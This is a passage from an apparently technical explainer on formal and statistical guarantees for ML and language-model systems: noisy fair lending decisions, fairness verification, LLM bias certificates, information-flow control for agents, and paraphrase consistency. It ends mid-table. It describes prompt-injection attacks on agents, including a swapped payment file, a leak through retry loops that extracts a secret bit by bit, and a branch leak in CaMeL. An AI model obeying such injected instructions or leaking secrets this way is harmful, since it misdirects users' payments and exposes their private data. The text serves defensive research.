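The obvious objection is that the noise makes decisions arbitrary. Some applicants who would have got a loan now don't, for no reason that the lender could find in their applications. This doesn't only affect borderline cases. An applicant who scores 3 points above the cut-off still has a 2.5% chance of denial. Less noise reduces that risk but weakens the guarantee:

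| Noise scale | ε | Counterpart of an applicant with a 0.50 chance | Chance of denial at 3 points above the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.068 to 0.932 | Almost zero |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.335 to 0.665 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.409 to 0.591 | 2.5% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.452 to 0.548 | 11% |

A sharp cut-off is arbitrary too, though less visibly. If the score can't reliably distinguish applicants who are 0.2 apart, a cut-off between them arbitrarily accepts one and rejects the other, with the same result every time. The noise at least gives both a similar chance. This justifies the noise for borderline applicants, but not for the strong applicant whom the lender turns down 2.5% of the time.

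The lender also has to control how often it draws the noise. An applicant with a 0.409 chance of success per application who can apply five times, with fresh noise each time, has a 0.93 chance of succeeding at least once. Drawing the noise once per applicant and storing it prevents this.

Some decisions don't need noise. If the lender sets an interest rate that changes gradually with the score, a small difference in score produces only a small difference in the rate.

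### Fair to each pair, unequal across groups

Suppose every applicant in one group has a counterpart in another group who earns $6,000 more but is otherwise identical. This difference is three steps of $2,000, so the scores can differ by up to 0.6 and the chances of approval by up to 0.26. The groups' approval rates could therefore differ by 26 percentage points without breaking the guarantee.

Matching people across groups like this also couples the two populations. Dwork and colleagues show that the gap in approval rates is at most the average distance between matched people. The matching with the smallest average distance gives the tightest limit, and that smallest average is called the Kantorovich distance between the groups. If no two people are more than 1 apart and D is the total variation distance, some decision rule that satisfies the definition produces a gap exactly that large.

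A hostile company could exploit this. In another of their examples, a minority makes up 10% of the population, and the distance splits people into those with high credit scores and those with low ones. Nine in ten members of the minority have low scores, compared with one in ten of everyone else. If a company shows an offensive advertisement to everyone with a low score, it drives away most of the minority but few other people. The company still satisfies the definition because it treats similar people identically.

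Requiring equal outcomes across groups, as well as similar decisions for similar people, can leave only trivial rules, such as showing everyone the same advertisement. Dwork and colleagues propose a compromise that keeps the requirement on similar people within each group but relaxes it between groups. The method matches members of the minority with members of the majority so that the average distance between matched people is small, then treats each minority member like their matches.

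### What tools have proved about networks

Nobody appears to have published a pRHL or apRHL proof of fairness for a deployed model. The lending pipeline above is an illustration. Published fairness proofs mostly cover only the network, and the networks are small and trained on public datasets.

Proving even the special case is difficult for an ordinary network that receives the protected attribute. In *Correct-By-Construction*, Zhang and Sun (2025) recount how a 2023 tool called Fairify performed on 25 networks. It proved none of them fair, finding counterexamples for 19 and reaching no answer for the other 6. For one network, which predicted income from census records with 85% accuracy, Fairify divided the possible inputs into 16,000 parts. After almost three hours, it had examined 21 of them and found counterexamples in 15.

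Tumlin and colleagues got further in 2026 by looking at one person at a time. They used the same kind of census data and two networks, one with hidden layers of 16 and 8 neurons and the other with a single hidden layer of 50. For each person, their tool tried to prove that the prediction stays the same when the protected attribute changes and the other features vary within a given radius:

| Radius for other features | Proved, 16 + 8 neurons | Time per person | Proved, 50 neurons | Time per person |
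|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 0.8 s | 87% | 0.7 s |
| 0.03 | 81% | 1.4 s | 82% | 10 s |
| 0.05 | 69% | 2.2 s | 71% | 22 s |
| 0.10 | 22% | 5.5 s | 27% | 99 s |

The first row adds little to ordinary testing, since anyone can run a network on two versions of the same record. The other rows cover infinitely many variations of each person, and the share of successful proofs drops quickly in those rows. A proof can fail even when the fairness property holds, and no proof here covers people outside the dataset.

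The proofs by Kresse and colleagues for the logic-gate networks described earlier cover all possible people, but only above a confidence threshold. They checked that at least one possible input exceeds each fairness threshold they found. For one small credit network, changing the applicant's age never changed the answer at any level of confidence. When a network is neither entirely fair nor entirely unfair, *FairQuant* (2024) calculates what percentage of possible inputs it can prove fair or unfair.

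Zhang and Sun tried to avoid verification after training. They started with a network that Fairify could prove fair. This step took between 2 and 38 minutes for their six datasets. During training, they randomly changed some of the recorded values of the protected attribute, using the same randomised response technique as the coin-flip survey. In tests, changing the attribute never changed the trained networks' predictions, whereas it changed between 3% and 74% of ordinary networks' predictions, depending on the dataset and attribute. Accuracy fell by at most half a percentage point on five datasets, and from 72.5% to 67.8% on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting reoffending.

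Zhang and Sun's proof is weaker than these results suggest. The theorem about a training step shows only that the updated network is "expected to be" fair, and its proof relies on approximations that hold best when updates are small and vary little. Small differences in score could therefore remain, and near a cut-off they could reverse a decision. Zhang and Sun ran the verifier on the initial networks but not on the trained ones, which they only tested.

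The networks that Francobaldi and colleagues trained with SMiLE fit the lending pipeline better, because each has a proved limit on how much the protected attribute can change the score. Adding Laplace noise before the cut-off would turn that limit into a value of ε. The researchers tested this kind of fairness on data about reoffending, crime and law school.

### Certificates for language models

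For language models, the available guarantees are statistical. Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, introduced a tool called LLMCert-B. It starts with a pair of prompts that differ only in the person's gender or race, such as a request to complete a sentence about a man or a woman in a given profession. It then works as follows:

1. Draw some random text and put it in front of both prompts.
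2. Run the model separately on each prompt.
3. Use an automatic detector to decide whether the two replies show bias.
4. Repeat this 50 times and calculate a 95% confidence interval for the probability of an unbiased pair of replies.

They did this for 250 gender pairs and 48 race pairs on nine models. Some of the added text was random tokens, and some came from varying known attacks on safety training. For five of the models, the average intervals with the attack-based text were:

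| Model | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.92 to 1.00 | 0.93 to 1.00 |
| GPT-4 | 0.80 to 0.96 | 0.93 to 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.60 to 0.83 | 0.73 to 0.93 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.44 to 0.67 | 0.66 to 0.88 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.22 to 0.42 | 0.85 to 0.99 |

These figures show the value of varying the attack at random. GPT-4's replies to the gender prompts were unbiased 99.9% of the time under one fixed attack, but its average interval fell to 0.80–0.96 when the attack varied. All nine models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are not a guide to current ones.

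Fifty samples can't establish that bias is rare. Even if all 50 pairs of replies are unbiased, the confidence interval for the rate of unbiased pairs starts at 0.93, so bias could still occur in up to 7% of cases. Each certificate also covers only one pair of prompts and one way of generating the added text. At 95% confidence, up to about 12 of 250 certificates can be expected to miss the true value.

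A high score means that, averaged over the added text, replies drawn under the independent coupling rarely contain a visible bias. A low score may partly reflect chance differences between the runs. Using the same noise in the runs could reduce these differences.

The certificates also depend on the detector. LLMCert-B's gender-bias detector agreed with human judges in only 76% of cases, and the confidence interval doesn't account for the detector's mistakes. A model can also score well by refusing to answer both prompts, as several did. Conversely, *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) warns that existing evaluations can count a reply as biased when it merely points out that a bias may exist.

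## Keeping hidden information out of an agent's output

The fairness guarantee let two applicants' chances differ slightly, but a password or a medical record should usually make no difference to what an outsider sees. In the secret-word experiment, the word still changed the model's stories even when the model was told to keep it secret. A proof therefore has to rely on the program around the model.

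An *agent* is a program that calls a language model, runs tools such as email and web search, and acts on the results. Its starting state contains the user's request, the conversation so far and all the data its tools can reach. Non-interference for an agent means that data hidden from an observer can't affect the distribution of the observer's view:

agent ~ agent : visible data⟨1⟩ = visible data⟨2⟩ ⟹ view⟨1⟩ = view⟨2⟩

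The view has to include the agent's actions as well as its text. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which an outsider shares a page of true and false claims about someone's health and asks the agent to delete the false ones. The agent writes nothing about the person, but the outsider can learn which claims are true by seeing which ones remain.

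The definition also covers *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read. The attacker's text counts as the hidden data, and the view is the set of decisions that must not depend on it, such as who receives a payment. Non-interference then means that changing the email can't change the recipient.

### Labels, and leaks through branches

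*Information-flow control* enforces such rules by labeling every value. A result gets the combined labels of everything that went into it. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) marks secret data S and untrusted data U. A value can have either mark, both or neither. A tool that emails outsiders can then reject text marked S, and a payment tool can reject a recipient marked U.

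It is easy to get this wrong when a program branches. Suppose a bank balance is secret, and an agent runs this code:

```
rich ← true
tmp  ← true
if balance > threshold:  tmp  ← false
if tmp:                  rich ← false
if rich:                 email the outsider
```

Suppose also that the system marks a variable S whenever the program changes it inside a branch that depends on a secret. If the balance is high, the first branch sets tmp to false and marks it S. The second branch doesn't run, so rich stays true and unmarked. If the balance is low, the first branch doesn't run, so tmp stays unmarked. The second branch then sets rich to false without marking it. The variable rich counts as public in both runs, yet it reveals whether the balance is high, and so does the email.

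This leak comes from a skipped assignment, so a system that labels only executed steps will miss it. J. S. Fenton described the problem in 1974. Garby and colleagues found it in CaMeL, a 2025 defence against prompt injection in which one model writes a program from the user's request and a second, isolated model reads untrusted text.

### A language for agents

Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language (or *calculus*) for writing agents and proving things about them. Values in LLMbda never change once created. An if-statement produces a new value, which gets the condition's label whichever branch runs. In the example above, tmp would be secret in both runs.

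Only the conversation with the model changes. It has a single label, which combines the labels of all the messages sent so far. The model's reply gets this label too. If the reply contains code, that code runs under the conversation's label, and everything it computes keeps that label. The proof therefore needs no assumption about what the model writes.

If an agent had only one conversation, a single secret message would make every later reply secret. LLMbda has two commands that prevent this. *Fork* makes a temporary copy of the conversation and discards it after use, while *clear* empties the current conversation. Here is a program that reads a secret diary and then writes a greeting:

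```
let note  = fork (let _ = clear in @("Summarise: " + diary)) in
let reply = @"Write a short birthday greeting" in
reply
```

The @ sign sends a message and returns the model's answer. The summary is secret, but it exists only in the fork. The main conversation never includes the diary, so the second call sends the same prompt whatever the diary contains. The black-box call rule then lets us pair equal greetings in the two runs. We can pair the summaries in any way, because nothing visible depends on them.

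Because the conversation can change, a program can leak a secret by adding a message only when the secret has a certain value. Suppose a program tells the model that x is false, sends "Set x = true" only if a secret bit is true, and then asks for x. If the bit is false, the program never sends the middle message, so the conversation and the answer stay public. Anyone who sees a public "false" learns the bit. LLMbda therefore doesn't let code in a branch that depends on a secret add to a public conversation. When the bit is true, the program stops with an error at the middle message.

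### Why some runs may fail to finish

The program still leaks the bit, because it finishes when the bit is false and stops early when it is true. To rule this out, we would have to know in advance that no label check will fail and no loop will run forever. No method can establish this for every program, and some of an agent's code doesn't exist until the model writes it.

Garby and colleagues instead prove *termination-insensitive* non-interference, which allows hidden data to affect whether a run finishes but nothing else in the observer's view. If a label check stops a run, that run counts as one that never finishes.

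A leak of one bit per run can be serious if the runs repeat. CaMeL retries failed attempts in an ordinary Python loop that doesn't track labels. According to Garby and colleagues, an attacker can use this loop to test a new condition on each attempt, see whether the label check blocked it, and extract a whole secret bit by bit. LLMbda can include the retry loop in the program that the theorem covers. But the theorem covers only one run of that program, so an operator who automatically restarted blocked runs would recreate the problem.

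A program without randomness meets the definition if its two runs have equal views whenever both finish. The definition is harder to state for random programs. Garby and colleagues first tried comparing the distributions of views among runs that finish, but this wrongly rejects some programs. Consider a program that flips a fair coin and, on heads, does a secret computation that runs forever if a secret bit is 1. If the program gets past this step, it prints the result of the flip. Half the finished runs print tails when the bit is 0, and all of them do when it is 1, so the distributions differ. But the secret has only stopped some runs from finishing, which the definition is meant to allow.

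Their condition uses a third distribution. Let μ(v) be the probability that run A finishes with view v, and ν(v) the same for run B. Each set of probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the probability that the run doesn't finish. The condition requires numbers ω(v), adding up to at most 1, such that

μ(v) ≤ ω(v) and ν(v) ≤ ω(v) for every v

For the coin program, ω can assign 0.5 to heads and 0.5 to tails. Garby and colleagues derived the condition from a general theory of computable information, then found that Smith and Alpízar had proposed essentially the same one in 2011.

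### The condition as a coupling

Ordinary couplings require both runs to finish with the same probability. Avanzini and colleagues remove this restriction by adding an outcome ★ for a run that doesn't finish, so that each run's probabilities add up to 1. With this addition, we can show that three statements are equivalent:

1. The numbers ω(v) exist.
2. The larger of μ(v) and ν(v), summed over all v, is at most 1.
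3. Some coupling gives the two runs equal views in every pair, except where at least one of them is ★.

Statements 1 and 2 are equivalent because each ω(v) must be at least as large as both μ(v) and ν(v). The smallest possible ω(v) is therefore the larger of the two, and a valid ω exists exactly when these maxima add up to at most 1.

To get from statement 1 to statement 3, we draw a view v with probability ω(v) and assign any leftover probability to the case where neither run finishes. Given v, run A finishes with v with probability μ(v)/ω(v) and otherwise gets ★. We treat run B the same way, using ν(v)/ω(v). Run A then finishes with v with overall probability ω(v) × μ(v)/ω(v) = μ(v), as required, and run B with probability ν(v). If both runs finish, they have the same view.

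Conversely, statement 3 implies statement 2. For each view v, the event that at least one run finishes with v has probability at least the larger of μ(v) and ν(v). These events can't overlap for different views, because both runs would then have finished with different views, which statement 3 rules out. Their probabilities therefore add up to at most 1, and so do the maxima.

Suppose an observer can see "yes" or "no". Run A gives these with probabilities 0.6 and 0.2, and run B with probabilities 0.5 and 0.3. The maxima are 0.6 and 0.3, which add up to 0.9, so the condition holds. The coupling is:

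| | B: yes | B: no | B: ★ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A: yes** | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| **A: no** | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| **A: ★** | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| **Total** | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 |

Suppose the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4 in run A, and 0.5 and 0.5 in run B. The maxima add up to 1.1, so the condition fails. Both runs always finish, so ★ can't account for any difference. The condition therefore requires equal distributions for programs that always finish.

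The coupling also limits how much can leak. If one run finishes with a view that the other doesn't share, the other must be ★. Garby and colleagues prove that half the summed difference between μ and ν is therefore at most the average probability that a run doesn't finish. In the passing example, the difference is 0.1 and the bound is 0.2. If only 1% of runs failed to finish, the bound would be 0.01.

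### Proving it for every program

The main theorem is that every LLMbda program, including those that run code written by the model, satisfies this condition, whatever the observer is allowed to see. To prove it, Garby and colleagues construct ω by defining a second way to run a program.

This *skipping semantics* runs the program normally until a label shows that the observer may not see the result of a computation. It then skips the computation and returns an empty value with a hidden label. In the greeting program, it would skip the model's summary of the diary. The proof needs three facts:

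- The skipping version finishes with any given view at least as often as the real program does. Hidden computations can't change visible values, so skipping them only removes opportunities to run forever or fail a check.
- It gives the same distribution for any two starting states that look alike to the observer, because it never uses the data in which they differ.
- Its probabilities add up to at most 1.

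The skipping run's distribution can therefore serve as ω for both real runs. We couple each real run with the same skipping run, so that the real run either ends with the same view or doesn't finish.

Smith and Alpízar built ω for a simpler language by deleting the hidden commands from the program's text. That doesn't work here, because some of the code and labels don't exist until the program runs. The skipping semantics has 76 rules, and Garby and colleagues checked the whole proof in Lean. The interpreter that runs LLMbda programs and calls the model is also written in Lean, and they proved that it matches the semantics in the theorem.

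### Endorsement

Strict labels rule out many ordinary requests. If a user asks an agent to pay the bill described in an untrusted file, the account number has to pass from that file to the payment tool. *Endorsement* is an explicit command that marks such a value as trusted. It is a deliberate exception to non-interference, and a reviewer can find every place where a program uses it.

LLMbda's endorsement command can remove the U mark but not the S mark. A second theorem shows that secrets stay protected no matter what the program endorses or what the attacker writes in the untrusted data. Garby and colleagues call this property *insulated* non-interference.

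An attacker might try to get the model to write endorsement commands. These have no effect in code that came from untrusted text, because the result still gets that code's label. But if an earlier endorsement has removed the U mark from the attacker's text, code made from that text counts as trusted and can endorse other data. One proposed safeguard marks every endorsed value and prevents it from being endorsed again.

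Another safeguard is to endorse only values from a fixed list. If an agent sorts emails into eight categories, an attacker can influence its choice by at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The program has to endorse the value before testing whether it is on the list. If it tested the untrusted value first, the branch would be untrusted too, and the endorsement inside it would have no effect. Garby and colleagues haven't yet proved formal guarantees for either safeguard.

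### Results on banking tasks

Garby and colleagues wrote an agent called Randori in LLMbda and compared it with CaMeL on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection. Randori first practises on made-up data, so that errors from real, untrusted data can't influence its plan. It then writes a final plan, including any endorsements, before it reads the real data.

There were 16 tasks and 9 attacks on each, and every combination ran three times. Some CaMeL runs didn't complete, so its totals are smaller:

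| System | Model | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 (75%) | 281 of 432 (65%) | 430 of 432 |
| Randori | Qwen3.7-plus | 36 of 48 (75%) | 274 of 432 (63%) | 432 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 (65%) | 257 of 432 (59%) | 432 of 432 |
| CaMeL, checks off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 (67%) | 96 of 135 (71%) | 239 of 240 |
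| CaMeL, checks off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 (71%) | 104 of 144 (72%) | 378 of 382 |
| CaMeL, checks on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 (38%) | 70 of 233 (30%) | 231 of 231 |
| CaMeL, checks on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 (38%) | 148 of 357 (41%) | 357 of 357 |

Randori completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its checks off, and many more than CaMeL did with them on. The comparison is unequal because Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's rules, in a looser form, and can endorse data. The figures without attacks are also imprecise because they come from only 16 different tasks. The 75% for GPT-5.2, for example, has a margin of error of about 19 points.

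The security results are weak evidence for label checks, since CaMeL resisted over 99% of attacks without them. In 97 of the 144 combinations, the attack needs a step that the plan for the user's task would not normally include, so writing the plan before reading untrusted data almost always stops these attacks. In the other 47 combinations, Randori resisted 421 of 423 attacks and CaMeL without label checks resisted 279 of 282.

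Both successful attacks on Randori involved the same task. The user asks the agent to make a payment described in a file, and the attacker replaces the file's contents with a different payment request. Turning off endorsement stops this attack, but it also stops the agent from doing the task when no one has tampered with the file. Without endorsement, completed tasks fell from 36 to 30 with Qwen and from 31 to 26 with MiMo.

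### What other systems guarantee

CaMeL has no comparable theorem. FIDES, another 2025 system, keeps a label for everything its planning model has seen and checks each tool call against it. According to Garby and colleagues, FIDES has a non-interference theorem for one fixed agent loop, but its guarantee for secrets does not cover leaks through branches and assumes a deterministic model. Their own system competes with both, but the branch leak in CaMeL is easy to verify by hand.

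In *SPA* (2026), Girrens and Wang describe a newer system that checks the labels before anything runs. The model writes a complete plan, and the system then follows the labels through every step, including both branches of each condition. The check doesn't use the secret values, so rejecting a plan doesn't reveal them. A run can still stop partway if a tool fails on certain data. Girrens and Wang test the check but don't prove non-interference.

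SPA also keeps labels on data that an agent stores for later. Suppose an agent saves an invoice on Monday, and the user asks it to pay the invoice on Tuesday. The model that plans the payment sees only a description of the invoice, and the account number is still labeled untrusted. In tests on all four groups of AgentDojo tasks with a small model, GPT-5.4-nano, the label checks cut successful attacks from 4 in 949 to none. They also cut the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack from 53% to 29%.

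*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) focuses on what an agent can do after a check fails. The agent can ask a person or other approved authority to allow one exact tool call, and the approval doesn't carry over to later calls. It can also read risky material in a temporary copy of the conversation that may return only a fixed kind of answer, such as a ticket number and a severity level. An attacker could still make the copy return the wrong severity, so the operator has to decide whether to trust the answer.

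APPA also checks what a tool is about to read. This matters for a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single call, because the conversation contains nothing secret until the call has finished. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that no call can break a release rule without an approval for that exact call, but they say this is "not general noninterference". In 1,320 test runs, APPA let no attacks through. It beat two versions of FIDES on most measures, but the researchers had configured both versions themselves, without several of the rules that the office tasks tested.

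Shim and colleagues propose FlowSeal, a defence that uses a separate language model to check outgoing text. By their theorem, nothing derived from a secret reaches an outsider unless this model makes a mistake. In their tests, between 0% and 3.3% of the secret items leaked.

### What the LLMbda theorem assumes

The labels have to be correct. If a developer forgets to mark a salary database as secret, the theorem treats its contents as public. The developer also has to put a label check in every tool that sends data out.

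The theorem assumes that each model reply is a fresh random draw that depends only on the current conversation. A service that carries information over from earlier chats would violate this assumption. An agent could then discuss the diary in a fork, discard the fork, and still get a birthday greeting that mentions the diary.

In LLMbda, tools are part of the program, and the observer sees only the final result. Randori's test setup matches this because it updates the simulated bank account only after a run ends. An agent that sends real emails during a run does not match, because an observer could see emails from a run that later fails.

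The formal model doesn't include time either, so an agent that takes ten seconds longer when a medical record contains a diagnosis could satisfy the theorem and still reveal the diagnosis to anyone who times it. APPA's proofs also exclude timing. The theorem doesn't count a call to the language model as output, so it doesn't prevent the company that runs the model from reading every prompt, including those marked secret.

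The theorem compares two runs of an agent with the same model. If the model memorised a password during training, the password is in its weights in both runs and has no label, so the model can print it without violating non-interference. Preventing this requires protecting the training data, for instance with differential privacy.

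## Consistency when a question is reworded

Consistency under rewording is the hardest of the three claims to prove, because "means the same" has no formal definition, so a program can't check whether two questions do. For the other two claims, a program can check whether two loan applications differ only in the race field, or whether two starting states differ only in data marked secret. For rewording, someone first has to replace "is a paraphrase of" with a condition that a program can test, and the proof then covers only the rewordings that meet that condition.

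### Stand-ins for "means the same"

| Stand-in | Example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym table | "films" may replace "movies" | Changes in sentence structure, and meanings that depend on context |
| Templates | "If P then Q" becomes "if not Q then not P" | Most of the ways people actually talk |
| Generating program | Code that adds typos or changes the layout | Anything the code can't produce |
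| Human-judged pairs | People confirm that two questions ask the same thing | Every pair nobody has judged |

A synonym table can cover many rewordings. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, based theirs on each word's eight nearest neighbours in a space where words with similar meanings lie close together. This gave a typical film review 10³¹ permitted rewordings. But a table that ignores context also permits some rewordings that change the meaning. *Can NMT Understand Me?* (2022) gives the example of a programmer who asks to "clear" a register. One listed synonym is "shift", which is a different operation.

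Templates avoid such mistakes because logic guarantees how the answers relate. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 questions and used rules such as double negation to produce four variants of each, though few users would phrase a question that way.

Natural paraphrases are harder to control. Faghih and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to write paraphrases and discarded any that shared at least 80% of their words with the original. A language model and a separate classifier then checked that the meaning was unchanged. When people reviewed about 1,250 of the remaining pairs, they agreed that the two questions had the same meaning in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset.

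### One canonical form for every wording

The simplest proof makes the two wordings identical before the model sees them:

```
form   ← canonical(question)
answer ← Model(form)
```

If `canonical` returns the same form for both questions in every pair that the input relation allows, the black-box call rule shows that their answers have exactly the same distribution. This works well for extra spaces, invisible characters and differences in capitalisation. *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding* (2019) extends the approach to synonyms by giving all the words in a cluster the same code.

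As in the earlier income example, requiring exact equality has a drawback: if A must equal B and B must equal C, then A must equal C. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with typos. Both "at" and "aunt" can turn into "aut", so the two words must share a code. Other typos bring "about", "abet" and "abrupt" into the same group, so the model can no longer distinguish any of these words.

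Jones and colleagues therefore accept that some typos will change the code. A sentence usually has few enough possible codes that they can run the classifier on each one and check whether the answer changes. Averaged over six tasks, their best system classified 71.3% of sentences correctly under every permitted combination of typos. A system that used a typo corrector classified 35.3% correctly against only one simple attack.

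A chatbot could answer questions by first filling in a form. For example, a bank's assistant could turn both "How much did I spend on food in May?" and "What was my food bill for May?" into the category "food" and the month "May", and ordinary code would then look up the total. A language model still has to fill in the form, and it may do so differently for the two questions. But if a coupling makes the forms equal with probability 0.99, the distributions of answers differ by at most 0.01, because the rest of the program reads only the form. The developer then only has to test a short form instead of a free-form reply.

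### Replacing each question with a random rewording

If the forms can't be made equal, a system can reword every question at random. If the distributions of rewordings for two questions are within η of each other in total variation distance, the distributions of answers are too, provided the model sees only the rewording.

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) applies this to text classifiers. The system replaces each word with one drawn at random from a list of similar words, which can include the original. Suppose two reviews are identical except that one has "film" where the other has "movie". Each of these two words has a list of 100 words, and the lists share 95. A maximal coupling draws the same replacement for both with probability 0.95. Every other word has the same list in both reviews, so we can match its draws exactly.

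If the reviews differ in two such words, the classifier receives identical text with probability 0.95² = 0.9025, so η is at most 0.0975. If the system calls the original review positive with probability 0.80, it calls the changed review positive with probability at least 0.70. If the reviews differ in ten words, the bound on η rises to 0.40 and the guaranteed probability falls to 0.40.

The system can also classify many random rewordings and return the most common answer. That answer is the same for both reviews if its probability on the first review exceeds every other answer's by more than 2η. In the example, the gap is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60, which is enough for two changed words but not for ten. Because the system estimates these probabilities from samples, the result holds only with a chosen level of confidence.

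Longer lists overlap more, but they also contain worse substitutes. Ye and colleagues measured the effect on film reviews, using a small network and allowing an attacker to replace every word with a synonym:

| Maximum list length | Correct on original reviews | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 50 | 88.5% | 77.3% |
| 100 | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 250 | 84.8% | 80.0% |
| 1,000 | 67.5% | 65.1% |

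Certification can succeed even when every word changes because many words have identical replacement lists. If all the words linked to "film" through chains of synonyms fit on one list, they all get that list. They then have the same distribution of replacements, as they would with a canonical form.

The measurements by Faghih and colleagues suggest how much accuracy a more capable model would lose from random rewording. GPT-4.1 answered 94.0% of a set of school maths problems correctly in their original wording. Its average accuracy over all the wordings, which is what we would expect from picking one at random, was 89.7%. Taking the most common result across the wordings raised this to 93.6%.

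These figures are not guaranteed, because nobody measured how much the paraphrases of two different starting questions would overlap. When a language model writes paraphrases freely, bounding η requires comparing its outputs on two different prompts, which is the same problem the bound was supposed to help solve.

Asking a model to paraphrase the question before answering doesn't guarantee consistent answers either, since the original wording stays in the prompt. Faghih and colleagues tried this on short factual questions. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2% because it declined fewer questions.

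### Certificates for word substitution

Jia and colleagues trained the first models with proofs that covered every combination of word substitutions allowed by a table. They calculated the range of values that each part of a network could take, layer by layer, and trained the network to keep those ranges small. On film reviews, their small networks were right 75% of the time under attack, compared with 8% for models trained normally. Ye and colleagues used random rewording to reach a certified accuracy of 87.4% with BERT, an early transformer. One attack cut the accuracy of an unprotected BERT from 91% to 20.1%.

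Later work changed how the systems choose replacements. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Attack with Differential Privacy*, treat a sentence as a database and its words as records. Their certificate requires the top label's average score to be more than e^(2ε) times the second-highest label's, or about 2.7 times if ε = 0.5. *Text-CRS* (2023) makes closer synonyms more likely to be chosen than distant ones.

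*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses what amounts to a coupling argument. The system keeps a random subset of the words and replaces the rest. The proof uses the same subset for both texts, so they become identical if the subset contains none of the words that differ. If two words differ in a 20-word text, the probability of this is 0.55 when the system keeps five words and 0.81 when it keeps two, but keeping only two leaves little of the original text.

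The proof works only if the replacements depend only on the words that were kept. But the system uses synonyms of the words it removed, and those words can differ between the two texts. The certificates also rely on a factor whose estimate assumes that two events are roughly independent. The reported results for ChatGPT-3.5, which tolerated an average of 1.6 changed words in film reviews and 3.5 in news articles, are therefore better read as estimates than as proofs.

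Nobody appears to have published a coupling proof, in pRHL or a similar logic, that a language model system answers general paraphrases consistently. The certificates above come closest, but they cover word substitutions and tasks with short answers.

### Sampling pairs of wordings

The remaining option is to draw pairs of wordings at random, run each pair with shared noise, and count how often the answers disagree. The confidence bounds from the section on testing then apply, but only to the average disagreement rate over the questions and rewordings that the tester's program generates.

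Such an average can hide rare failures. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022) found that for about 91% of inputs, more than 90% of random substitutions were harmless, but almost every input had some harmful ones. A statistical bound may therefore be enough for ordinary users, but not against an attacker who searches for harmful substitutions.

Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, derive certificates for random typos and format changes, which they found can push a model's scores in one direction on average. If typos lower the score for "yes" by 0.5 on average, with a variance of 0.01, then by Chebyshev's inequality at least 95% of random typos change the score by no more than 0.5 + √(0.01/0.05), or about 0.95.

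The proposed remedy subtracts a correction from the score, which can bring answers to altered prompts closer to the original model's answers to clean ones. A constant correction doesn't change the difference between the scores from two runs of the corrected model. It can still prevent some decisions from changing by moving both scores away from a cut-off.

### Why the claim should be about the final answer

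As calculated earlier, small differences add up over a long reply. If rewording a question changes each token's distribution by at most 0.01, a coupling guarantees only about a 13% chance that two 200-token replies match completely. For 2,000 tokens, the guaranteed chance is about two in a billion. Guaranteeing a 95% chance for 200 tokens would require a per-token difference below 0.00026.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) describes a related difficulty in certifying models against tampered training data. A certificate for one token holds only if all the earlier tokens are unchanged.

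Most token mismatches between the answers to the original and reworded questions are only differences in phrasing, so the output relation should compare just the final answer or decision. The proof or test should bound the difference in that answer or decision directly instead of adding up differences between tokens.

The method used to extract a model's answer can change how consistent the model appears. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models with 12 versions of the instructions around each question. When they scored Gemma-2 by the probabilities it gave to the listed options, its accuracy on science questions ranged from 25% to 90%. When a language model judged the written answers instead, the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 versions fell from 28 percentage points to 0.5.

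Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from poor scoring. That explains large swings in average accuracy, but they still found inconsistency in their own human check. The answers to only 73% of questions were all correct or all incorrect across the 12 versions. For a set of graduate-level science questions, the figure was 52%.

Rewording a question can also change the form of the reply, such as from a one-word label to a paragraph. Liu and Meng (2026), in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, recommend tracking this separately from accuracy. For a relational claim, "no usable answer" can count as a separate outcome.

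### How often models change their answers

Faghih and colleagues graded factual answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and looked for questions that received different grades when reworded. For GPT-4.1, this happened with 29.7% of short factual questions, 21.0% of questions about common misconceptions, 15.1% of school maths problems and 7.7% of harder maths problems. Two different wrong answers count as consistent, so the rate of conflicting answers could be higher.

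Faulty paraphrases bias the figures in the opposite direction. If 4% of paraphrases changed the meaning and each question had five paraphrases, about 18% of questions would have at least one faulty paraphrase, though this wouldn't always change the grade. Faghih and colleagues report that their conclusions held under stricter checks.

Gu and Chen's templates largely avoid this problem. They tested these models in April 2026:

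| Model | Original question right | All five versions right |
|---|---|---|
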